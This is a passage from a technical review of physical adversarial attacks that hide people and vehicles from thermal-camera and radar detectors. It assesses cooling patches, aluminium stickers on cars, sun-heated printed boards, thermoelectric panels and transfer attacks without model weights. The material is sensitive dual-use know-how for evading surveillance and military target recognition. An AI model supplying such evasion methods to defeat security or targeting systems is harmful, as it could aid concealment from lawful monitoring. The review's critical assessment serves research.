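The physical test was small, with 112 images sampled once a second from eight videos. It covered distances of up to 4 metres, with two people in the frame and blocks on only one of them. The success rate was 95.7 per cent at 1 metre and 96.6 at 2 metres, but 36.0 at 3 metres and 31.0 at 4. Wei, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to their camera's low resolution (160 by 120 pixels), which distorts the shape of the blocks as the person moves away. They also acknowledge that the blocks drop out of view when the wearer turns. Surveillance cameras are rarely within 2 metres of the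 people they film, so the success rates at 3 and 4 metres are more relevant.

### Cut-out patches and curved strips

Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, again used aerogel but replaced the QR-code pattern with a simple cut-out. All the aerogel has about the same grey level in the image, so the search only has to find which pixels of the person to cover. It starts with a random value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and adjusts these values by gradient steps to lower the detector's highest score. One penalty limits the covered area and pushes the values towards 0 or 1. A second term rewards covered pixels for having covered neighbours, so that they form a shape someone could cut out.

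These penalties reduced the attack's success only slightly. With no penalty, the search hid every person in the digital test, but it used a fine speckled pattern that nobody could make. The penalty on area and in-between values lowered the success rate to 99.60 per cent, and the reward for clustering lowered it to 93.60 per cent.

The abstract reports a physical success rate above 90 per cent across different angles, distances, postures and scenes. The detailed results for people are less uniform. Starting from a standing person seen from the front, indoors and 4 metres away, the team changed one condition at a time:

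| Condition | Frames in which the detector missed the person |
|---|---|
| Front view, 4 metres, indoors | 94.67% |
| Turned 10 degrees | 92.04% |
| Turned 20 degrees | 89.05% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 83.38% |
| 6 metres away | 77.25% |
| Sitting | 76.70% |
| Outdoors | 87.70% |

Only the first two rows are above 90 per cent. Each row comes from about 200 frames, or 20 seconds of video, and the team did not test combinations such as a person sitting outdoors at 6 metres. Moving the camera back by 2 metres cost 17 points, more than turning the person by 30 degrees. (The same study reports 92.8 per cent for a vehicle, a harder object to keep cool for long.)

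In *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, Hu and Shi (2023) introduced AdvIC, an attack that uses cooling patches cut into two curved strips and worn inside the clothing. Each strip follows a Bézier curve, a smooth line defined by three points, and the attack uses particle swarm optimization to position the points. AdvIC hid 94.8 per cent of people from YOLOv3 in simulation and 67.2 per cent in physical tests.

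The physical rate had no obvious trend with distance. It was 58.4 per cent at 4.8 metres, 28.3 at 5.4, 61.4 at 6.0, 56.6 at 6.6, 82.7 at 7.2, 100 at 7.8 and 79.4 at 8.4. If the strips became harder to resolve as the person moved away, the rate should fall steadily, as it did for the insulating clothing beyond 7 metres. The jumps suggest that something else varied between sessions, perhaps the wearer's pose or the way the clothes hung. They also suggest that the average could easily have been 15 points higher or lower.

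### One pattern for every wearer

The simulated AdvIC attack computes new curves for every picture, typically using about 68 queries to the detector. A person can't change patches for each frame, so *Thermal Topology Collapse* describes an attack called UPPA that searches for a single pattern to use on everyone.

The pattern is a six-by-six grid of cooling blocks with curved edges. The search varies which blocks are included and how far each edge bends, with a limit that stops neighbouring blocks from overlapping. It tests every candidate on all the pictures in the set, with random folds and camera changes, and runs 50 candidates for ten rounds.

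In simulation, UPPA hid 62.42 per cent of people from YOLOv3. Results for the other eight detectors ranged from 20.20 per cent for DETR to 89.91 per cent for Faster R-CNN. The search appears to have used the same images for tuning and scoring, which would inflate these figures. A fairer test applied the pattern tuned on the FLIR images to four other data sets, where it hid between 34.27 and 77.01 per cent of people from YOLOv3, about 49 per cent on average.

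The physical test gave a much higher figure, 92.59 per cent, from 232 outdoor images taken at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The detector missed the wearer every time up to 6 metres and 85.29 per cent of the time at 8.4. (The rates for the seven distances average about 95 per cent, which doesn't quite match the overall figure.) The paper does not report how many people wore the pattern, so the 92.59 per cent is weak evidence that it works on everyone. The digital tests are better evidence of that because they included hundreds of strangers in street scenes, and they gave a rate closer to half.

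### Why the film sometimes beats the simulation

One might expect a physical attack always to do worse than its simulation. The six designs don't follow that rule:

| Design | Digital result | Physical result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | precision down 64% | precision down 34% | 3–15 m |
| Insulating clothing | precision down 88% | precision down 65% | 3–7 m |
| HOTCOLD Block | 40% hidden | 96% hidden at 1 m, 31% at 4 m | 1–4 m |
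| Cut-out patch | 94% hidden | 77–95% hidden | 4–6 m |
| AdvIC | 95% hidden | 67% hidden | 4.8–8.4 m |
| UPPA | 62% hidden | 93% hidden | 4.8–8.4 m |

Digital tests on FLIR cover many people in streets, at various distances and partly hidden behind other things. Physical tests usually have one or a few cooperative volunteers standing in the open in front of a fixed camera, which is easier for the attacker. However, a real patch loses some of its shape to folds, heat flow and blur.

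Whether an attack scores higher in simulation or in physical tests depends partly on how the simulation chose its pattern. AdvIC computed new curves for each picture, so its digital score was very high, and its single real pair of strips couldn't match it. UPPA used one pattern for all pictures, even in simulation. Its digital score was lower, and its physical score was higher than its digital one because the physical test conditions were easy.

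All six studies also count success by the frame or by the image. But for a guard or an alarm system, it matters whether the detector finds the person at any point while they are in view. In the best test of the cut-out patch, the detector missed the person in 94.67 per cent of about 200 frames, but it still found them in about 11 frames in 20 seconds, enough to catch them if a single detection raises an alarm. None of the six papers gives the share of videos in which the detector never found the wearer, though those with video could have counted this.

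### Does size, position, shape or texture matter most?

Patch size has the largest effect in the published comparisons. With four HOTCOLD blocks, increasing the side length from 6 to 16 per cent of the person's height raised the attack success rate from 13.2 to 59.8 per cent. Doubling the sides of the simulated bulb patch increased the drop in average precision from 64 to 95 per cent.

At large sizes, the other choices hardly matter. Seven HOTCOLD blocks with sides 16 per cent of the person's height hid 89.9 per cent of people. Seven blocks of the same size in random positions, moved by hand only to stop them overlapping, hid 88.4 per cent. Seven full squares of that size would cover more than half a square metre on a person 1.75 metres tall, which is most of the body's front. The search helps more with smaller patches. At the four-block setting that Wei, Wang and colleagues chose for their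 other tests, blocks placed by the search hid 40.4 per cent of people, against 23.9 per cent for blocks in random positions.

Wei, Yu and Huang tested the position and shape of their cut-out patch separately. The success rate was 59.68 per cent with the computed shape in five random places, and 54.16 per cent with five ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, in the computed place. It was 93.60 per cent when both were computed and zero when neither was. Position and shape therefore matter about equally in this test, and each depends on the other, as one would expect if the patch has to cover a particular part of the body's outline.

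There is little evidence that any particular shape is best. In Hu and Shi's tests, a plain circle hid 97.2 per cent of people and their curves hid 94.8 per cent, although they say the curves had the strongest effect of the shapes they tried. The circle also needed less than a third as many queries. Two straight lines hid 76.1 per cent. The shapes may also have differed in area, which would favour the circle. In the UPPA tests, curved edges did better than straight ones, at 62.42 per cent against 52.23, but allowing more complicated curves lowered the rate to between 39 and 47 per cent. Since a more flexible curve can imitate a simpler one, the drop suggests that the search had too many options to find the best shapes. Lemeire and colleagues had the same problem with their free-facing radar reflectors.

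Fine texture seems to matter least. In the digital bulb study, giving up pixel-level detail weakened the attack by about ten points of average precision, and replacing the cut-out patch's speckle with a single shape weakened it by only six. In the clothing study, a random pattern of squares did far better than a plain dark patch in simulation, but on real garments it beat full insulation by only 5.5 points.

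A patch also needs to contrast with the body. HOTCOLD blocks lost most of their effect when their grey level was close to that of skin and clothes. Cold worked better than hot for AdvIC, where two dark strips hid 94.8 per cent of people and two bright ones hid 78.2 per cent. The difference was smaller for UPPA, at 62.42 per cent for cold and 51.59 per cent for hot. Many people in the FLIR images are bright against a darker street, so a dark patch stands out on them. Hot patches might work better on a hot day, when the ground is warmer than the person.

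Nearly all of these comparisons are digital. The exceptions are the filmed tests with control garments and blank boards, in which an optimised pattern hid people better than a plain one of the same size.

### What the tests leave out

The farthest of these tests was at 15 metres, and most stayed under 10. At 100 metres, a person is about 14 pixels tall in the typical camera described earlier. The UPPA pattern would be three or four pixels wide and each of its blocks about half a pixel, so the camera would record one blurred cool spot. Lenses differ, so the number of pixels on the person is a better guide than the distance in metres. Detectors also miss more people at that size without any attack, so a long-range test would need an unpatched person beside the patched one for comparison.

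None of these tests filmed people from a drone or a high mast. A camera pointed 60 degrees below the horizontal records a flat patch on the chest at half its height, and mainly records the head and shoulders, which most of the patches leave bare. The patterned clothing might work better than a single patch because its pattern repeats over the whole garment, but its weak results from the side suggest that it works much less well when part of the pattern is out of view.

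Every detector in these studies handled each frame separately, but many surveillance systems add a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and predicts where a person should appear next. A tracker that bridges gaps could follow someone using the 11 detections in the cut-out patch test, as long as they did not all come at once. A tracker that needs several detections in a row before starting a track might never start one. A system with a fixed camera can also flag anything warm that moves without a neural network, and a patch designed to lower an objectness score has no obvious effect on that.

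The owner of a detector can retrain it on images that include patches like these. After Wei, Wang and colleagues did this in simulation, the average precision of YOLOv5 under their attack rose from 43.0 to 91.6 per cent, close to its score with no attack. Other designs kept more of their effect after retraining. All of these tests were digital, and the physical tests used detectors trained without patches.

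## Can a thermal attack hide a vehicle outdoors, and for how long?

Researchers have hidden real parked cars from a thermal detector at close range on a warm, sunny day, and their method still worked an hour after the engines stopped. Nobody appears to have published a physical test on a vehicle at night, in rain, or from more than about 100 metres away.

A vehicle is harder to model than a person. Skin stays close to one temperature, while a car has a hot engine, warm tyres and cool panels, whose temperatures change with the weather and how recently the car was driven. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest this as one reason earlier thermal attacks concentrated on pedestrians.

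### How cold a metal film looks

Many designs for vehicles use materials with low emissivity, such as aluminium film, which mostly reflects its surroundings. If the camera recorded all wavelengths, and everything the surface reflects had one temperature, the apparent temperature would follow from

$$\sigma T_{\text{app}}^{4}=\varepsilon\,\sigma T_{\text{s}}^{4}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_{\text{env}}^{4}$$

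Here *T*<sub>app</sub> is the apparent temperature, *T*<sub>s</sub> the surface's real temperature, *T*<sub>env</sub> the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, and ε its emissivity. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ cancels out.

Take a surface at 300 K (27 °C) covered with film of emissivity 0.1. Under a clear sky that radiates like an object at 250 K,

$$T_{\text{app}}=\big(0.1\times300^{4}+0.9\times250^{4}\big)^{1/4}\approx 256\ \text{K}$$

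so the film looks as if it were at about −17 °C. Park the same car under a roof at 295 K and the film looks like 295.5 K, barely different from the roof. The paint beside it matters too, because a detector responds to the contrast between the two. Zhu and colleagues put the emissivity of a car's surface at about 0.8, which gives these figures:

| Setting | Surface | Surroundings | Film looks like | Paint looks like | Difference |
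|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 300 K | 250 K | 256.5 K | 291.9 K | 35.4 |
| Overcast sky | 300 K | 285 K | 286.6 K | 297.2 K | 10.6 |
| Under cover | 300 K | 295 K | 295.5 K | 299.0 K | 3.5 |
| Under cover, panel warmed by the engine | 320 K | 295 K | 297.8 K | 315.5 K | 17.7 |

The same film is ten times as conspicuous under a clear sky as under a roof. Subtracting the formula for film from the formula for paint shows why:

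$$\text{difference in radiation}=(\varepsilon_{\text{paint}}-\varepsilon_{\text{film}})\,\sigma\,\big(T_{\text{s}}^{4}-T_{\text{env}}^{4}\big)$$

If the car and its surroundings are at the same temperature, the film looks the same as the paint in the infrared image, however shiny it is. If the car is colder, the film looks warmer than the paint.

What the film reflects also depends on the direction of view. A film on the roof, seen from a drone, reflects the sky, while a film on a door, seen by someone standing nearby, mostly reflects the ground and whatever is parked opposite.

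In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) compute how bright each material looks from its emissivity and temperature alone, leaving out reflected radiation. They argue that a vehicle's own emission dominates because the vehicle is usually warmer than its surroundings, and conclude that a change in air temperature brightens or darkens the whole pattern but keeps its relative contrast. Ignoring reflection is a fair approximation for paint or ceramic but a poor one for bare metal. In the example above, reflection supplies 81 per cent of the radiation leaving the film under the clear sky and 89 per cent under cover. Their formula would give the film an apparent temperature of 169 K, or −104 °C, in both places.

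Huang and colleagues tested their patches, which are mosaics of industrial materials, only in simulation. They report that the patches hid vehicles 56.5 per cent of the time on average across snowfields, deserts and city streets at night. The metal tiles in the simulated scenes were probably darker than a real camera would have recorded.

### Aluminium stickers on two real cars

Zhu and colleagues wanted one set of stickers that would hide a car from every side. They first built a thermal model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L, chosen because one of them owned one. They photographed the car with a thermal camera while the engine was running, cut the pictures into panels, and laid the panels over a three-dimensional mesh of the car. Software could then draw the car's thermal image from any angle and distance.

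They then searched for the stickers' shapes by having a computer deform a three-dimensional blob, cast its shadow, and fill the shadow with a dark grey that stands for aluminium film. Earlier methods adjusted a flat outline directly and needed rules to stop it crossing itself or splitting into pieces. Using a shadow removes the need for those rules, which excluded many shapes that might have worked. A handful of control points and four penalties keep the blob smooth enough for someone to cut the shadow's outline out of film.

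The drawing software is differentiable, so the search could follow the gradient from the detector's confidence back to the blob, which requires access to the detector's weights. Zhu and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN fine-tuned on the FLIR street images and optimised five stickers together. At each step they randomly changed the stickers' outline, position and grey level to allow for careless cutting and changes in temperature. Their model of the stickers still gives each one a single grey level at a time, whereas real film would reflect sky in one part and ground in another.

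On drawn images, the stickers hid the car in 96.31 per cent of views, compared with 18.26 per cent for random shapes and 2.10 per cent for the bare car. The views covered the full circle around the car in steps of 20 degrees, elevation angles from level to directly overhead in steps of 6 degrees, and distances from 1 to 8 metres. The rate was above 80 per cent at most angles and distances, but dipped at 2 metres and in two opposite directions.

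Zhu and colleagues also tested Wei and colleagues' cut-out patch method on the same model. It hid the car in only 14.97 per cent of views, fewer than random shapes did. Wei and colleagues had reported 92.8 per cent for vehicles in their filmed test, using a detector for aerial images. According to Zhu and colleagues, those vehicles were model cars, the method works only within about 30 degrees of the front, and it computes a new pattern for each image.

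Before trying a full-sized car, Zhu and colleagues tested scaled-down stickers on 1:24 model cars, which they warmed with hot water and placed on a turntable. The detector missed the models 84.86 per cent of the time with the stickers, 35.37 per cent with random shapes and 19.08 per cent with nothing on them.

The main test used two real A200Ls, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The team filmed them in open and underground car parks with a camera 1 to 2 metres above the ground, and took 3,688 images from 30 videos. The same car carried the optimised stickers, random ones and none in turn:

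| | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised stickers | 91.49% missed | 88.42% missed |
| Random shapes | 6.21% missed | 5.72% missed |
| No stickers | 0.66% missed | 1.86% missed |

This is the best evidence so far that a thermal attack can hide a vehicle. The detector almost never missed the bare car, so the stickers caused the misses. Random shapes cut from film did little, so sticking metal on a car is not enough to hide it. The result on real cars was only about five points below the result in simulation, a smaller drop than in most of the tests on people.

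The test covers a narrow range of conditions, though. Zhu and colleagues used the same car model that they had photographed for the simulation, and they filmed on one kind of day. The camera was only 1 to 2 metres high, so the steep views from above come only from the drawn images and the turntable. The 3,688 images come from two-minute videos of two cars, so many are nearly identical and they provide less information than the same number of independent images would.

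The apparent-temperature formula predicts a much weaker pattern in the underground car park, but Zhu and colleagues combine all the places into one rate, so their results don't test this directly. Comparing running and stopped engines gives a partial test. They suggest that the rate fell with the engine off because the pattern was less clear. This is consistent with the table of apparent temperatures, where the contrast under cover is about five times as high on a warmed panel as on an unheated one, yet the rate fell by only three points. Good thermal cameras can detect differences of less than a tenth of a degree, and many stretch the contrast of each frame, so a faint pattern may still be clear in the image the detector receives.

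### Printed boards that the sun heats

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured print instead of metal. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones, so a printed board left in the sun develops warm and cool areas that a thermal camera can see. The team printed colour gradients on foam boards, photographed them with ordinary and thermal cameras at the same time, and trained a small network to predict the thermal grey level from the colour. They could then tune one printed pattern against both visible-light and infrared detectors.

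They describe the temperature of the board with a simple balance between absorbed sunlight and emitted heat:

$$T_{\text{surface}}=\left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma}+T_{\text{air}}^{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs and *G* is the power of the sunlight on each square metre. Long and colleagues give α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With strong sun of 800 watts per square metre, air at 25 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the equation gives 112 °C for black and 51 °C for white. Those temperatures are too high, because the equation ignores wind. If a light wind removes 20 watts per square metre for each degree that the board is warmer than the air, black settles at about 52 °C and white at about 31 °C. The gap between them shrinks from 61 degrees to 21.

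The gap also depends on sunlight. Long and colleagues note that some solar radiation arrives even in cloudy weather, but at night *G* is zero and the equation gives every colour the temperature of the air. They report no test at night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

For the field test, the team put boards 1.2 metres square on the roofs of real civilian cars and filmed them from drones carrying both kinds of camera. They report that three boards, each tuned on a different detector, worked at distances from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres, and from all directions around the car. Each board stopped working once the angle between the board and the camera passed 50 or 60 degrees. The results are mostly ranges and example pictures, and the team doesn't give the share of frames in which the detector missed the car.

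In one of the team's comparisons, captioned as real-world, the patterned board hid cars from infrared detection 75.6 per cent of the time, against 4.6 to 10.9 per cent for single-colour boards. But the comparison may come from edited images, because its rate for visible images, 71.5 per cent, is the same as one of the team's digital scores.

Even so, this is the only one of these tests that used a thermal camera to film real cars from the air, and it covered much longer distances than the others. With the typical camera described in the first section, the board would appear about ten pixels wide at 100 metres.

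### A panel that controls its own temperature

Unlike a printed board or a metal film, a powered panel can respond when the weather changes. Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDisplay*, built one from thermoelectric coolers, flat devices that pump heat from one face to the other when a current runs through them. Reversing the current reverses the flow, so each device can heat or cool. The panel is a nine-by-nine grid of coolers, each 4 centimetres square. Sensors measure the coolers' temperatures, and a controller adjusts the current until each reaches its target, anywhere between 20 and 50 °C.

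The search for a pattern uses only the detector's confidence scores. Its objective has three parts:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{obj}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{ht}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{ep}}$$

The first part is the detector's confidence that a person is present. The second penalises large temperature differences between neighbouring coolers, because heat leaks sideways and blurs the pattern. The third adds up how far each cooler's temperature is from the air temperature, which is roughly proportional to the power needed to keep it there. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third parts.

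These penalties weakened the attack but reduced the power it needed. With the first part alone, the simulated panel hid 59.6 per cent of people and needed 253.8 watts. With all three, it hid 48.2 per cent and needed 196.2 watts. A panel with random temperatures hid 29.6 per cent.

In the physical test, a volunteer held the panel in front of the body, so the results are not direct evidence about vehicles. The detector, YOLOv5, missed the volunteer 96.1 per cent of the time at 2 metres but only about 42 per cent at 5 metres. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to their camera, which recorded just 160 by 120 pixels. Moving outdoors lowered the miss rate by 12.1 points.

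Scaling the panel up to a vehicle would be difficult. A panel 36 centimetres square uses 196.2 watts, so covering two square metres would take about 3 kilowatts for as long as the vehicle had to stay hidden. All of that power becomes heat that has to leave from the back of the panel, where a camera on that side might see it. The panel's coldest setting is 20 °C, so on a 5 °C night it would still look warm against the surroundings.

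### Tanks, and cameras that use the mid-wave band

Military vehicles are almost absent from this work. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, used a digital attack that altered pixels around targets in infrared images so that a neural network missed the targets but an expert could still recognise them.

Other digital studies attack detectors of ordinary vehicles. Hu and Shi's curved strips hid an average of 42.5 per cent of vehicles across several detectors, well below the 94.8 per cent of people they hid from YOLOv3. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports success rates of 82.2 per cent for triangles, 77.4 for lines and 50.4 for ellipses. Ellipses did worst on vehicles but not on people, so a shape that works on one kind of target may not work as well on the other.

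No preprint appears to describe a physical thermal attack on a military vehicle, or any such attack filmed with a mid-wave camera. Defence laboratories may have run these tests without publishing them as preprints. Two of the published teams include researchers at military institutions. Several of Long's team work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, but they tested their attack on civilian cars. *AdvDyn*, written mostly by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, says its method improves the "battlefield survivability of military assets", but the method was tested on people.

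The data that militaries use for this purpose differ greatly from the images in the attack studies. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes a US Army collection of mid-wave videos of military and civilian vehicles, recorded by day and by night at distances of 900 to 5,000 metres. The vehicles look very small and distorted, and background fills most of each frame. The shortest of these distances is nine times the longest in the drone test and more than a hundred times the longest simulated distance for the car stickers. A telephoto lens can magnify a distant vehicle, but the air in between absorbs some of the vehicle's radiation and emits its own, which weakens the contrast of any pattern.

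The wavelength band matters as much as the distance. The car-sticker, printed-board and thermoelectric tests all used long-wave cameras, and *AdvDyn* lists the lack of a mid-wave version among its limitations. At 300 K, an ideal radiator emits about 170 watts per square metre in the long-wave band (8 to 14 micrometres) but only about 6 in the mid-wave band (3 to 5 micrometres), where sunlight at the ground supplies roughly 10. Reflected sunlight therefore has little effect on a long-wave camera but a significant one on a mid-wave camera. In daylight, a metal film that looks dark in the long-wave band could look bright in the mid-wave band, at least from directions where it reflects the sun. An attacker who didn't know which type of camera the other side used couldn't predict whether the stickers would look dark or bright.

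### What changes over minutes, hours and days

A film needs no power. In *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) expect patches based on emissivity to last longer than bulbs, insulators or hot and cold blocks, which they describe as complex, expensive or short-lived. But a film can lose its contrast even if its emissivity stays the same, because the temperatures of the vehicle and its surroundings keep changing.

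How fast this happens depends on the thickness of the metal. Warming a steel car panel 0.8 millimetres thick by one degree takes about 2,900 joules per square metre. If the panel loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree of difference from its surroundings, it gets about two-thirds of the way to a new temperature in three minutes, so a passing cloud could change the contrast on a parked car within minutes. Armour 20 millimetres thick holds 25 times as much heat and would take about 80 minutes. After sunset a tank would stay warmer than its surroundings for longer than a car would, which would help a film on its sides stand out. In the morning its armour could still be colder than the ground and trees around it, and the film would then look brighter than the paint, the opposite of what the search assumed.

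Wind brings any surface closer to air temperature, so it weakens patterns made by sunlight or heaters, as in the printed board example. Its effect on a metal film is mixed, because it cools a sun-warmed car but doesn't change the sky that the film reflects. *AdvDyn* lists heat lost to moving air, sideways heat flow and drained batteries as weaknesses of heated patches, and Huang and colleagues make a similar point about sun and wind. Neither study measured how quickly the attack's effect fades.

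**Rain and dirt.** None of these studies tested a wet or dirty vehicle, but physics suggests that water would be a serious problem for metal film. A layer of water less than a tenth of a millimetre thick is opaque to thermal infrared and has an emissivity of about 0.96, so wherever it covers the film, the camera detects the water's radiation instead of the film's. Dew would have the same effect, and it forms mostly on clear nights, when the cold sky would otherwise give the film its strongest contrast. Dust and mud also have high emissivity. If a layer with an emissivity of 0.9 covered half of the film evenly, the average emissivity would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the contrast under the clear sky in the table would drop from 35 degrees to about 14.

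Moving a vehicle to a different background can cancel the effect even if the weather stays the same. The only measurements come from *AdvDyn*, which tested patches of foil and insulating tape on people. The same patch hid people 94.45 per cent of the time indoors, 82.42 per cent in open country and 52.78 per cent in a city. A version tuned for open country hid them 91.18 per cent of the time there and 31.03 per cent in the city.

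*AdvDyn* describes a small panel whose emissivity changes by 0.32 when a voltage is applied, so one device can show either pattern. With the matching pattern, it hid people 82.35 per cent of the time in the countryside and 56.25 per cent in the city. The light and dark parts of the panel differed by only 2 to 3 °C in apparent temperature. The formula gives about that difference when the surroundings are about 8 °C cooler than the panel, so the pattern on such a panel would also fade on a vehicle that had cooled to the temperature of its surroundings.

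## How much must the attacker know about the model?

Hiding a model's weights protects it only partly. Hiding its training images as well protects it more, though an attacker can win back some of that protection with simulated images. Researchers usually sort attackers by what they have:

| What the attacker has | How the attacker builds the attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Follow exact gradients on a private copy |
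| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Try many changes and keep those that lower the right answer's score |
| The training images, but not the model | Train a surrogate on the same images and rely on transfer |
| None of these | Train a surrogate on simulated images and rely on transfer |

If the model returns a full list of scores, an attacker who queries it can see whether a change helped slightly, but if it returns only a label, the attacker sees no effect until the label changes.

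### What the weights add

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how every pixel affects the loss in one backward pass. An attacker who sees only the model's scores could estimate this gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but an 88 by 88 radar chip has 7,744 pixels, so a single PGD step would take thousands of queries. Score-only attacks therefore use perturbations with few parameters. Three scattering centres have 21 parameters, so 22 queries are enough for a rough gradient.

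A copy of the model also lets an attacker test a pattern on thousands of images, discard the failures and estimate how often the final version will work, without the model's owner seeing any of it. Repeated queries to someone else's system would leave a record of nearly identical images, if the system accepted outside queries. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that military and maritime surveillance systems don't allow such queries.

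An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how the network will process an image, but may still not know where the radar will be, whether the sky will be clear, or how the sensor's software will crop and rescale the picture. In the SAIPAS simulations the attacker had the weights throughout, yet a single reflector was about half as successful when the attacker knew the radar's direction only to within 45 degrees as when the attacker knew it exactly. Under a roof, metal film on a car also loses most of its contrast with the paint, whether or not the attacker knows the detector's weights.

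Some attacks that assume access to the model's weights don't need it. The genetic algorithm in SAIPAS uses only the classifier's loss, so it should also work for an attacker who can submit images and calculate the loss from the probabilities the classifier returns.

### Attacking one radar classifier through another

Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn the same task from the same images tend to learn the same cues. Some of those cues are accidental features of the dataset, such as the contrast between vehicle and ground in MSTAR.

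*TAN* trains two networks against each other to find image changes that depend less on one classifier's peculiarities. The generator alters a radar image to fool the surrogate, and the attenuator modifies the altered image to restore the right answer. The attenuator must also leave ordinary images recognisable, so it can't succeed by erasing the picture. The generator scores well only if its image fools the surrogate both before and after this repair. A change that still works after the repair is more likely to fool a different classifier too. *TAN* describes the attack as needing no prior knowledge of the victim, but its experiments use only MSTAR, so the attacker still has the same kind of data as the victim.

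Peng and colleagues, largely the team behind SMGAA, measured how much that data is worth. They used SAMPLE, a collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs 1,345 radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. They trained eleven target networks on the measured images. They then trained a small network, ResNet-18, once on the measured images and once on the simulated ones, and used each version as the surrogate. These are the results for PGD, with changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255:

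| How the attacker makes the change | Targets | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Random uniform noise | All eleven networks | 0.13% |
| Surrogate trained on simulated images | All eleven networks | 24.97% |
| Surrogate trained on measured images | The ten other networks | 51.87% |
| The target's own weights | ResNet-18 | 99.63% |

Better transfer methods narrow the gap between the last two rows. An attack that accounts for small image shifts reached 78.67 per cent with the surrogate trained on measured images, and one that uses a trained generator reached 79.53 per cent. An owner who kept the weights secret but trained on a public data set would therefore still be vulnerable to most digital attacks of this strength.

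How well an attack transfers also depends on which network it was built on and which it is used against. An attack built on ConvNeXt fooled Swin-T on every image when both were trained on measured data, but fooled the small radar network A-ConvNet on only 30.63 per cent. SAIPAS reflector layouts also transferred unevenly between networks. An attacker who can't identify the target network's design would therefore face a wide range of possible success rates.

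Knowing the target's design helps an attacker little without its training data. Attacks built on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on simulated images fooled the ResNet-18 target on 19.93 per cent of images, below their average across all eleven networks. They fooled ConvNeXt, which has a quite different design, on 44.31 per cent.

### When the attacker has only simulated images

An attacker who relies on simulated images is in the hardest of the four positions, but still has a chance. People who want to hide a vehicle usually own it, so they can model its shape better than the radar's owner can. They also need to know the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing direction. Peng and colleagues suggest that they could learn these from intelligence and intercepted signals, and could work out a satellite's viewing direction in advance from its orbit.

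The attack weakens because the surrogate's gradient points partly the wrong way. In the earlier example of a simple classifier with 16,384 pixels and weights of equal size, a change of five grey levels per pixel moved the score by 3.3. If the attacker guesses the right direction for only 60 per cent of the pixels, the wrong 40 per cent cancel an equal number of right ones, and the score moves by a fifth as much, 0.66. The probability of the correct class then falls from 88 per cent to 79 instead of 22, so the classifier still answers correctly. Yet 0.66 is about 25 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size, so even guesses slightly better than chance are useful to the attacker.

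The transferability estimation attack (TEA) that Peng and colleagues propose tries to improve these guesses without seeing the target or any measured image. The ideal surrogate would have gradients on simulated images that line up with the target's gradients on measured ones. The attacker can't calculate that, so TEA uses a stand-in:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L^{*}(x+n),\,\nabla_x L^{*}(x)\big)+\cos\big(\nabla_x L^{*}(x),\,\nabla_x L^{0}(x)\big)\Big]$$

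Here *x* is a simulated image, *n* is random noise, *L*\* is the loss of the surrogate being improved and *L*<sup>0</sup> is the loss of the original surrogate. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term rewards a gradient that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly, since a measured image will also differ from its simulation. The second term keeps the surrogate close to what it originally learned about the vehicles.

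TEA first retrains the surrogate to classify simulated images correctly and to keep its gradients stable under noise. It then freezes the weights and adjusts two settings. One smooths the sharp corner in the function that each neuron applies, and the other reduces the influence of the layers that sit beside the network's shortcut connections. A search over 50 trials picks the pair of values with the highest stand-in score.

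Peng and colleagues tried 100 random pairs of settings and compared the stand-in score with the attack's actual success on the eleven targets. The correlation was 0.85 for the original surrogate and 0.94 after retraining, so an attacker could rank surrogates quite reliably without testing them on the target.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, TEA raised PGD's average success rate from 24.97 to 47.36 per cent, while the best rival method reached 32.13 per cent. With ConvNeXt, TEA raised it from 39.02 to 52.72 per cent. TEA brought the attacker close to the 51.87 per cent achieved with a surrogate trained on measured images, although the comparison is with plain PGD and not with the stronger transfer methods.

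In the tests, a surrogate that was worse at recognising real vehicles could be better for attacking another classifier. Adding noise to the simulated training images raised the surrogate's accuracy on measured images from 66.47 to 90.91 per cent but cut the attack's success rate from 24.97 to 17.56 per cent. The full TEA treatment lowered accuracy to 46.82 per cent and raised the success rate to 45.22 per cent, averaged over five runs.

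These figures cover changes to pixels. Peng and colleagues tested something closer to an object in the scene by combining TEA with SMGAA, which adds simulated scattering centres. They computed three centres for each of 100 simulated images and added the same centres to the matching measured images. The average success rate over four networks was 26.25 per cent with the ordinary surrogate and 35.25 per cent with TEA. With TEA, the rate ranged from 28 per cent on ResNet-18 to 40 per cent on A-ConvNet.

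In SMGAA's original test, where the attacker had the weights, three scattering centres fooled networks on 87.2 per cent of images. Without the weights, the attacker seems to lose more than half of that effect, though the comparison is rough because the data sets differ. The test that produced the 35.25 per cent figure also keeps SMGAA's physical shortcuts, including the freedom to place a centre in the radar shadow, so the figure is not an estimate of what real reflectors would do.

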